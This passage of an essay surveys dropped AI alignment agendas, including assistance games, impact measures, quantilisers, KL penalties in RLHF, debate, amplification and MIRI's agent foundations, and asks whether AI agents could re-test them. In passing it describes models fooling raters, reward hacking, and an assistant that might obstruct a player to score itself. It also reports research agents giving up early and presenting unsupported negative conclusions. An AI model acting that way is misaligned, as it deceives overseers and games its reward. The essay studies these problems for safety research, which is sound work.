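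Market making was a single proposal, which Evan Hubinger posted in 2020. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still cites it, but no community formed around it, so there was no research program to abandon. STEM AI and microscope AI were also mostly proposals. The other three ideas on the list produced a series of papers. Debate, along with the related idea of amplification, and the "agent foundations" research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did too, though the list left them out.

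### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. Researchers now usually call it an "assistance game". A person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to infer this from what the person does.

Suppose a user asks for "the report", and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she means the long version and a 40 per cent chance she means the short one. In this invented example, the right version is worth 1 to her, the wrong one is worth −1, and having to answer a question takes away 0.1. Sending the long version is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. So the assistant asks because it is unsure, and programmers don't have to write a rule telling it to.

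Most chatbots learn instead from people's ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so they can gain by fooling their raters. In an assistance game, an AI gains nothing by fooling the user, because its reward depends on whether she actually gets what she wants.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that, despite this advantage, researchers largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings. Planning under uncertainty about somebody's goals seemed to require too much computation. The method also needs a model of how people behave, and an assistant trained with a poor one may misread real people. The forum reply raised a similar worry that if the true goal is not among those the assistant considers, further evidence can make it confident in a wrong goal, and it will then stop asking.

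Small-scale work continued throughout, on problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues moved to Minecraft, a block-building video game, where an AI assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the goal and the player's next action, and uses those predictions to search through possible moves.

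With a simulated player, the new assistant built about 27 per cent of the house and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to the game, and using the method in chatbots is still only a plan. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made assistants trained with the standard method slightly more helpful, but it undermines the safety argument because, they warn, such an assistant might learn to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

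Theory has advanced too. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who play many rounds. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, the pair have 10^20 joint strategies to choose from. The paper measures their shortfall as

α × (reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (reward earned).

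It gives efficient learning methods with which the pair earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible reward. No efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Learning is also slow. Unless the two share a code in advance, halving the average shortfall below 63 per cent takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning for the general game is still too slow to do while a robot is running, and gives exact solutions only for cases where one step resolves the robot's uncertainty.

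Assistance games have therefore revived, on a small scale and outside commercial chatbots. Stuart Russell co-authored the 2016 paper, the Minecraft paper and the paper on learning methods, so the revival came largely from the group that had never stopped working on assistance games.

### Impact measures

A robot told to fetch a box may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention the vase. Impact measures try to prevent this without listing everything people care about. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising actions that put states of the world out of reach, since a broken vase cannot become whole again. Alex Turner and colleagues' version, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. For each other goal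 i, let Qᵢ(a) be the best the robot could do at that goal after action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) the best it could do after standing still. Then

adjusted reward = reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains count as well as losses, so the robot also pays for acquiring new powers.

In an invented example with two other goals, each is worth 10 if the robot stands still. The direct path to the box earns 5 but breaks the vase, which lowers the two goals to 4 and 9. A detour earns 4 and leaves them at 10 and 9. The penalty is 7λ/20 for the direct path and λ/20 for the detour. If λ is 1, the direct path scores 4.65 after the penalty and the detour scores 3.95, so the robot breaks the vase. If λ is between about 3.3 and 80, it takes the detour, and above 80 it does nothing.

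Most of the main papers on impact measures date from 2017 to 2020. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, wrote openly about his doubts while still working on the idea. If people can build powerful AI but cannot align it, he wrote, the first person who sets the aggressiveness too high or discards the measure "ends the game". He also could not see how limiting any single agent would help if the world went wrong gradually through many systems. Yet he put a 65 per cent chance on some version of his method solving the side-effect problem for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the agents were less capable than humans. One grant-maker funded Turner for his way of working, not his research direction, and said he shared other researchers' view that impact measures were very unlikely to solve the core problems.

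Impact measures also faced technical obstacles. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) finds that they are limited to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require the system to observe the state of the world. Other researchers worried that in the real world the measure would mostly register things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. Overman and Bayati add that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ.

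Overman and Bayati have since reused the penalty. They replace the other goals with scores from weaker overseers, which together restrain a more capable AI agent, and adjust the penalty's strength as the agent works. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the older research on side effects as background for teaching language models to use software tools safely. Few people now work on a general measure of impact, but the agenda seems to have been absorbed into research on supervising AI agents, which still uses parts of its mathematics.

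### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2015, while a researcher at MIRI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A machine that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause a crash if that makes the most money. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the range of things a competent human trader might do. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, weighted by its original probability.

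The safety guarantee holds because the procedure makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before. If one human action in 1,000 would cause a disaster and q is 10 per cent, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 100, however badly the designers wrote the score. Taylor also proved that if designers know only that the base distribution keeps hidden harm low on average, no other method achieves a higher score than a quantiliser for a given limit on worst-case harm.

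The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. A machine that makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. A quantiliser's performance is also limited, because it chooses only among actions that were already fairly likely.

The later essay *when to use quantilization* calls quantilisers one of the best innovations in AI safety. It says they have received little attention because researchers were unsure what problem they solve that other methods do not. It also cautions that Taylor's result assumes actions can be much worse than they look but not much better. If hidden effects can be astronomically large in either direction, the essay argues, only plain imitation of humans is safe.

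People also disagree about whether anyone could build a quantiliser. A reply published by Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train one an open problem. Commenters on *explained simply quantilizers* think it would be easy to get one from a language model by sampling many answers and choosing among the best, though one commenter expects it to perform poorly. The two views are compatible, since choosing among finished answers requires no training. But this method takes a lot of computation when q is small, because finding the best one in a million answers requires generating about a million.

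### Is the penalty in RLHF a quantiliser?

A forum reply argued that the field had adopted quantilisers without noticing. Developers who train a language model with RLHF usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The reply called this a more elegant form of quantilisation, which developers took up because without it the model's output turned to mush. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If β(a) is the original probability of answer a and π(a) the new one, it is

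KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)),

the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become.

Quantilisation and KL regularisation both improve on a trusted distribution and limit how far the result can move from it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call quantilisation "closely related" in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. But a quantiliser limits the largest increase in any answer's probability. KL regularisation limits only an average, so one answer's probability can increase enormously if the rest stay near their original values.

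A quantiliser with q = 10 per cent has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, from the original distribution. Suppose that a disastrous answer originally has a probability of one in a million and scores extremely well. The quantiliser raises that probability to at most one in 100,000, while a system free to use any distribution with a KL divergence of up to 2.3 can raise it to about 20 per cent. If the original probability were one in a billion, the quantiliser would raise it to at most one in 100 million, but the other system could still raise it to about 13 per cent.

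When scores are bounded, a KL penalty gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantiliser. With a penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to β(a) × e^(score/λ). If scores can differ by at most R, no answer can become more than e^(R/λ) times as likely as it was under β, which is the quantiliser's guarantee with e^(R/λ) in place of 1/q. With R = 1, the limit is about 7 when λ = 0.5, but about 22,000 when λ = 0.1, which is too high to offer much protection. The limit is also derived for the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Taking the best of N sampled answers is closer to Taylor's idea than the penalty is, because it makes no answer more than N times as likely.

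Cohen and colleagues found a further weakness in RLHF, which starts from a model that only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good Bayesian imitator must give some probability to simple actions that people would never take, because it cannot rule them out. Training can then make those actions more likely with little increase in KL divergence. The researchers proved this for an idealised imitator and found related but milder behaviour when they trained a real language model. A quantiliser using the same imitator would have the same errors, but it could multiply the probability of each by at most 1/q.

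The forum reply itself noted that the protection can weaken if developers train in several stages and measure the penalty only against the previous stage. An answer that became ten times as likely at each of six stages could go from a one-in-a-million chance to near certainty.

Developers' reasons for using the penalty were partly related to Taylor's concern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that over-optimised models produce nonsense, repeat themselves or switch languages, which supports the account that the penalty was meant to prevent garbled text. But *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives two purposes, preserving linguistic competence and preventing "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions staying close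 to a "known safe policy". Garbled text is also a result of a model pursuing a flawed score too far, which was the problem Taylor's mathematics addressed, but there is little sign that developers got the penalty from her. Quantilisers themselves are dormant, while the penalty, a related method with a weaker guarantee, is widely used.

### Debate and amplification

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped a person could judge an argument about a question she could not answer herself.

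Suppose one system claims to have added up 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one of them. An opposing system says the total is wrong, so the first system must give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal is also wrong, and the opponent points to it. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. In the general result, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a modest amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

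In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues also proposed in 2018, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving these to copies of an AI model. Developers train the model to imitate the whole arrangement, then repeat the process with the improved model. Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent. Its ideal limit is HCH, an endless tree of people consulting one another, which one forum reply called abandoned. By 2023, most of the staff of Ought, an organisation that had run experiments on splitting up questions, had moved to a new organisation that makes a research assistant. Amplification looks dormant as a separate agenda, but recent papers on supervising AI cite it as background, and debate still uses its central step of splitting a problem into parts.

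Debate's main theoretical problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest system breaks its claim into many plausible steps and the honest system knows there is a mistake but can't locate it. The example above avoids this because the honest system can always find the wrong half. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes progress on the problem through the "prover-estimator" protocol, in which one system breaks up the claim and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the proofs still rely on idealised conditions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on debate should centre on learning, because a proof that honest answers win is of little use if training doesn't teach a model to find them.

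The experiments of 2026 are encouraging, with one exception. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) both state their main findings in their titles. The second paper, in which the feedback comes from AI judges instead of people, leaves to future work the "fuzzy" tasks that no automatic check can score, although it says that debate would be most valuable there. The exception is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The result for weaker models matters because developers would prefer cheap AI judges to slow and expensive human ones. The studies used different tasks and measures of success, so they don't directly contradict one another, but a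 developer could not yet assume that a weak AI judge will benefit from debate.

Debate was never dropped. According to the 2023 survey, the largest laboratories were relying almost entirely on the wider family of methods that includes debate. New theory and experiments were still appearing in 2026.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

MIRI wanted to work out what an ideal reasoning agent is before anybody built a powerful one. In ordinary probability theory, for instance, a reasoner must be certain of every logical truth. But it seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi to give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm, the logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They proved that if these probabilities are treated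 as prices, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. MIRI also studied agents that are part of the world they reason about, and agents that would let people correct them or switch them off.

From about 2017 MIRI put much of its effort into newer projects that it mostly kept private, and in 2020 it reported that these had gone badly. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Since this judgment was about the time available, the mathematics could still have been on the right track. In 2025 MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a book calling for a halt to developing superhuman AI.

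Alignment researchers still argue about why so few others continued work on agent foundations. One researcher, whom MIRI once supported, thinks that when the field's pioneer admitted defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. The same researcher also blames MIRI for poor organisation and for engaging too little with earlier research. Critics of the approach argue instead that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong without regular tests against reality, and that agent foundations offered few such tests. Both explanations could be true. A shortage of tests would also explain why an outsider could not tell whether the programme was close to success when MIRI turned away from it.

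The agenda is dormant at MIRI, which created it, but a few people elsewhere continue with related mathematics. Some of them study whether different minds will tend to divide the world into the same concepts. Supporters of this work cite experiments in which separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. Critics doubt that any particular AI system's concepts will match these shared ones closely enough for people to use them to steer it. Most of this research appears in forum posts, so its size is hard to measure.

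### The tally

Debate and amplification have separate rows below because they fared so differently.

| Agenda | When interest fell | Main reasons given | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Soon after 2016, for complex tasks | Too much computation, and no good model of people | Revived on a small scale |
| Impact measures | After about 2020 | Worked only in simple worlds, and helped only if everybody used them | Absorbed into research on supervising AI agents |
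| Quantilisers | Never attracted many people after 2015 | Unclear purpose, and no agreed way to train one | Dormant, though RLHF uses a similar penalty |
| Debate | Did not fall | Obfuscated arguments and weak judges remain problems | Active |
| Amplification | By about 2023 | Hard to get working | Dormant as a separate agenda |
| Agent foundations | By 2024 at MIRI | Too little time left | Dormant at MIRI, with small efforts elsewhere |

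Of the six agendas, one is active, one has revived, one has been absorbed and three are dormant. Nobody has refuted any of them, but none has been vindicated, because none has yet made a highly capable system safe. At most, one could claim that the penalties have been partially vindicated.

Excluding debate, one of the five dropped agendas has come back. Even if these five were a random sample, that result would be compatible with anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent of all dropped agendas coming back. The sample is not random, because it includes only agendas that researchers still remember. The five cases are also not independent, because the arrival of capable language models drew attention away from all of them within a few years, and many of the same people worked on several.

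The labels also involve judgement. Counting absorption as a return gives two returns in five, and accepting the forum argument about RLHF gives three. The oldest of the five agendas dates only from about 2015. Ten years after *Perceptrons* appeared, a similar tally would have listed neural networks as dormant.

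## Does the historical record apply to dropped alignment agendas?

Nobody has refuted any of the five dropped alignment agendas, and assistance games have already come back on a small scale. The cases of continental drift and neural networks suggest an argument for keeping such agendas alive:

1. Some ideas that researchers dropped were later vindicated.
2. Dropped alignment agendas resemble those ideas.
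3. Keeping a dropped agenda alive is cheap.
4. So alignment researchers should keep some of their dropped agendas alive.

Some dropped scientific ideas were later vindicated, but that would be true even if only one in a thousand were. Reviving dropped alignment agendas makes sense only if the chance of vindication is high enough to justify the effort, and nobody has measured that chance for scientific ideas in general, let alone for alignment. Vindication would also have to come in time to be useful. A thirty-year delay in accepting continental drift was tolerable for geologists, but alignment researchers may not have that long.

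### How alignment differs from geology

Alignment is a young field, and most of its dropped agendas left little evidence for or against them. Engineers at Stanford and SRI spent years trying to train hidden layers before they gave up, so their departure was real evidence of difficulty. Few alignment agendas got a comparable attempt, so their abandonment is weaker evidence against them. But they also had less evidence in their favour than continental drift did. By 1935 anyone could examine the matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, while most of the dropped alignment agendas had a few theorems and some experiments in toy environments. Their chances are therefore probably close to those of new ideas in general, most of which fail.

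The subject matter of alignment research also changes. A geologist in 1965 was studying the same earth as Wegener, but AI developers keep replacing the systems that alignment researchers study. Much of the early work on impact measures assumed a machine that could observe the state of its surroundings, and developers then put most of their effort into language models. An agenda can be right about a kind of system that nobody builds. It can also become relevant again when developers change what they build. Now that they let language models use software and act on their own, side effects matter more, and researchers have started reusing impact penalties.

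Geologists could measure magnetic stripes, and the 2012 image contest measured each entry's error rate. Nobody can run an equally direct test of a method for overseeing AI systems more capable than people until such systems exist, and a failure then might be impossible to undo. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but the results may not carry over. Success would also be hard to recognise, because if a developer used a quantiliser and no disaster followed, the system might never have been dangerous. A mathematical guarantee helps because it holds for any system that meets its assumptions, but somebody still has to check whether a real system meets them.

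Finally, many agendas are plans, which work only if developers carry them out, whereas the continents moved whether or not anyone believed it. Alex Turner's main worry about impact measures was that one careless developer could undo everyone else's caution. Failed drugs and neglected statistical methods are therefore closer comparisons than continental drift.

This difference partly supports keeping dropped agendas alive. Unlike contradictory theories, which cannot both be true, two plans can both work, so a second plan is useful as a backup. In the earlier example of 30 researchers and two approaches that could both succeed, moving a few people to the weaker approach was worthwhile as long as its chance of success with unlimited staff was above about 2.1 per cent.

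### Who is working on the wrong problem?

Lakatos tested theoretical programmes by asking whether their members had drifted to less interesting problems, or even to problems of their own making, and he thought Carnap's programme had failed. He added that researchers may not notice how far they have drifted, and that such drift can help a programme survive almost any criticism.

Agent foundations is the obvious alignment agenda to test in this way. MIRI started from the question of how to make a very capable AI system safe, and some of its best-known work concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Philosophers and statisticians had discussed that problem for decades before MIRI. It is hard to connect this work back to the original question, and nobody seems to have used it to make an actual AI system safer. By Lakatos's test the agenda appears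 to have been degenerating, but so would most mathematics shortly before the final theorem. One check is to ask the researchers each year to list the steps between their current problem and the original one. If the list keeps getting longer, they are probably drifting.

John Wentworth, who works on theory himself, makes a similar complaint about most of the rest of the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He says that most of them work on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival, and that newcomers who look at the hard problems see nowhere to start and turn back to easier ones.

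Wentworth illustrates this with two imaginary researchers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some small results and feels he is making progress.

If Wentworth is right, researchers left the hard agendas because they were hard, so their leaving is only weak evidence that the agendas were wrong. But a critic in the discussion of the essay objected to its example of Alice and Bob, arguing that nobody has proved either one's problem unsolvable and that the known objections concern the worst case. People may be stopping at the first apparent hurdle, in which case Alice gave up too early and Bob was right to continue.

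An organiser of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as one of the few places where research was going in the right direction, also replied, calling blanket dismissals silly. The organiser defended mainstream work such as debate, tools for finding concepts inside a network, and demonstrations of alarming behaviour, which can influence policy. But the organiser also thinks that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and potentially crucial, though it may arrive too late or never deliver, and warned that contempt for mainstream researchers makes it harder to win support for theory. Another person agreed that mainstream research is valuable, but argued that an extra researcher would now do more good in theory because it is far more neglected.

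Wentworth and the organiser both want more support for theory, and they differ mainly over the value of mainstream research. The commenter's argument about the extra researcher is the better basis for keeping a dropped agenda alive, because it requires only that the first few people on a neglected approach add more than the last few on a popular one. That can be true even if most current research is worthwhile. Wentworth's charge would justify moving far more people, but it depends on knowing which problems are the bottlenecks, and specialists disagree about that.

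The history of AI can support either side. Some language researchers long dismissed neural networks as learning only surface patterns, while the networks kept improving. One commenter thought critics of mainstream alignment research were repeating this mistake. But the work that led to today's language models was also unpopular at times. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anybody noticed an important paper on how performance improves as models grow.

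Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

### What a deadline does to the odds

Alignment researchers may need a working method before developers have systems too capable for anyone to correct. Whether that point will come is disputed, but if it does, an idea revived afterward will be no use.

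The following numbers are invented. Suppose that half of the dropped ideas that eventually return take more than 30 years, and that an idea which is going to return is equally likely to do so in any year, given that it has not returned yet. The share that return within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/30).

For five years this is about 11 per cent. In the earlier example, which also used invented numbers, an idea that researchers dropped for lack of a tool had a 5.7 per cent chance of vindication. Its chance of vindication within five years is therefore 0.057 × 0.11, or about 0.6 per cent. That is below the 2.1 per cent threshold, so the idea is no longer worth working on, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether it is right.

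If research runs ten times faster, perhaps because AI systems do much of it, five years produce 50 years' worth of work. About 69 per cent of eventual revivals then happen in time, which raises the chance to 3.9 per cent, above the threshold.

| Years until the deadline | Chance at ordinary speed | Chance at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5.1% |
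| 25 | 2.5% | 5.7% |

At its ordinary speed, research would take about 20 years to bring the idea to the threshold. To meet a five-year deadline, it would have to run about four times as fast.

The 30-year figure fits the three best-known cases. Neural networks took about 20 years to return, continental drift about 30 and Bayesian statistics about 60. But those cases are famous partly because the wait was so long, and historians rarely write about ideas that were out of favour for only a few years. Assistance games returned, in a small way, nine years after the paper that introduced them. If half of all revivals took less than ten years, the chance of a revival within five years at ordinary speed would be 1.7 per cent, still a little short of the threshold. The famous delays also come from periods when few people were working on the idea. A small continuing effort is meant to shorten the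 delay, so the figures in the table may be too low for an agenda that somebody still works on.

The speedup may also come too late. AI systems that speed up alignment research would probably speed up the development of more capable AI too, which would bring the deadline closer. If research runs at ordinary speed for four years and ten times faster only in the fifth, the five years contain 14 years' worth of work and the chance is 1.6 per cent. Faster research also doesn't help an agenda that depends on a kind of AI system that does not exist yet.

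Forecasts of how much time is left differ widely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that many forecasts of explosive progress expect AI systems to do AI research themselves before long. Leading developers take the idea seriously. In June 2026 Anthropic published a post titled "When AI Builds Itself", and in July OpenAI said that one of its models had helped to train a smaller one, saving its researchers several weeks. However, some core members of Kirgis and Kapoor's team are known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent.

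Neither view settles whether to keep a dropped agenda alive. The table gives 2.1 per cent for someone who expects a deadline in two years and research at ten times the ordinary speed, and 2.5 per cent for someone who expects 25 years at ordinary speed. The case for keeping an agenda alive is weakest for people who expect a short deadline without much faster alignment research. That combination is plausible because AI agents do best when a program can score their results, and progress in alignment is often hard to score.

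### Can AI agents re-test old agendas cheaply?

Two researchers working on an agenda for 20 years would cost $8 million at the salaries assumed earlier. AI agents could greatly reduce that cost if they could run the experiments for an old idea and report whether it now works.

Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. Both were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

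The way these agents failed matters for dropped ideas. One agent had to design a detector that warns when a certain kind of model's input data has changed in character. It rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no signal could work. An agent that re-tested a dropped alignment agenda in the same way could produce a confident negative result from a test too weak to detect success, as Palmer did when he looked for stomach bacteria with the wrong stain.

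According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents made small corrections but "never backtracked at the level of the project". They could have started fresh copies of themselves that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely used them to begin again. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and did not allow an agent to report failure. The study is also small, with two questions and five runs, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

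In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how often people and two AI agents returned to approaches they had left. They used seven competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate predictive model. A program compared successive versions of each entrant's code and counted a return when a version resembled an earlier one more than it resembled the version just before it, provided the entrant had tried something different in between.

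| | Top human entrants | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score setbacks recovered | 79% | 89% | 41% |
| Versions checked for a return | 5,838 | 658 | 344 |
| Returns to an earlier approach | 531 (9.1%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |

If they had returned to old approaches at the top entrants' rate, Codex would have done so about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31 times. Codex was better than the top entrants at regaining a lost score, but it did so by adjusting its current approach and almost never by returning to an old one.

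In 78.5 per cent of the cases where top human entrants did return to an earlier version, they ended with a better score than that version had. This suggests that going back is a useful habit for agents to acquire. But the figure doesn't measure how often dropped ideas are vindicated, because the entrants chose which approaches to reopen, presumably the promising ones, and brought back what they had learned in the meantime.

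The comparison covers only ten runs of Codex and three of MLEvolve, and four of the Codex runs were very short. The agents had 12 hours, while the people worked for days or weeks and had more time to change their minds. Both agents used a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, but Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar failure in stronger models on a different kind of task, so the small model is probably not the whole explanation.

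Yan and colleagues suggest giving agents a searchable record of their own earlier work. An archive of dropped alignment agendas could also be used this way, giving agents that re-test old agendas access to the failed experiments and the reasons people gave for stopping.

*AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour from an automated research system used in more than ten scientific fields. The agents would give up on an idea after one negative result, even though first experiments often fail because of a programming mistake. At other times they kept repeating a mediocre approach until a person ordered them to try something else. The AI reviewers also undervalued ideas that were unlikely to work but would matter a great deal if they did, as most dropped ideas would. Sun and colleagues then had the reviewers rate likelihood and impact separately, so an unlikely idea with exceptional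 impact now gets the same score as a likely idea with medium impact.

These observations come from using the system, so they do not show how often agents give up too soon. It is also unclear how easily developers could fix the problem, because Sun and colleagues list premature abandonment in one place as a visible failure that another round of AI criticism can repair, and elsewhere as an invisible one that the system cannot yet address.

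Agents are already useful for part of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago. An agent could rerun the old experiments on impact measures with a current model, or check how well a language model performs when it chooses among its best few answers as a quantiliser would. Both tasks have a clear procedure and a result that a program can score. Agents would help much less with agent foundations, where the hard part is often deciding what to prove.

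If half of the work on an agenda is engineering and agents do it ten times faster, while the other half takes as long as before, the agenda advances only about 1.8 times as fast. Its chance of vindication within the five-year deadline rises from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. For that chance to reach the 2.1 per cent threshold, engineering would have to make up about 83 per cent of the work.

At $3,000 a run, the $200,000 that one researcher costs each year would pay for about 66 runs, excluding computing. But checking the results also takes time. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts on each question to spend days grading the papers, and a dropped agenda has few experts left. Those experts could best use their time by designing the test before any agent starts and confirming that it would detect success if the idea worked. Several agents could then try the idea from scratch, without seeing one another's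 failures.
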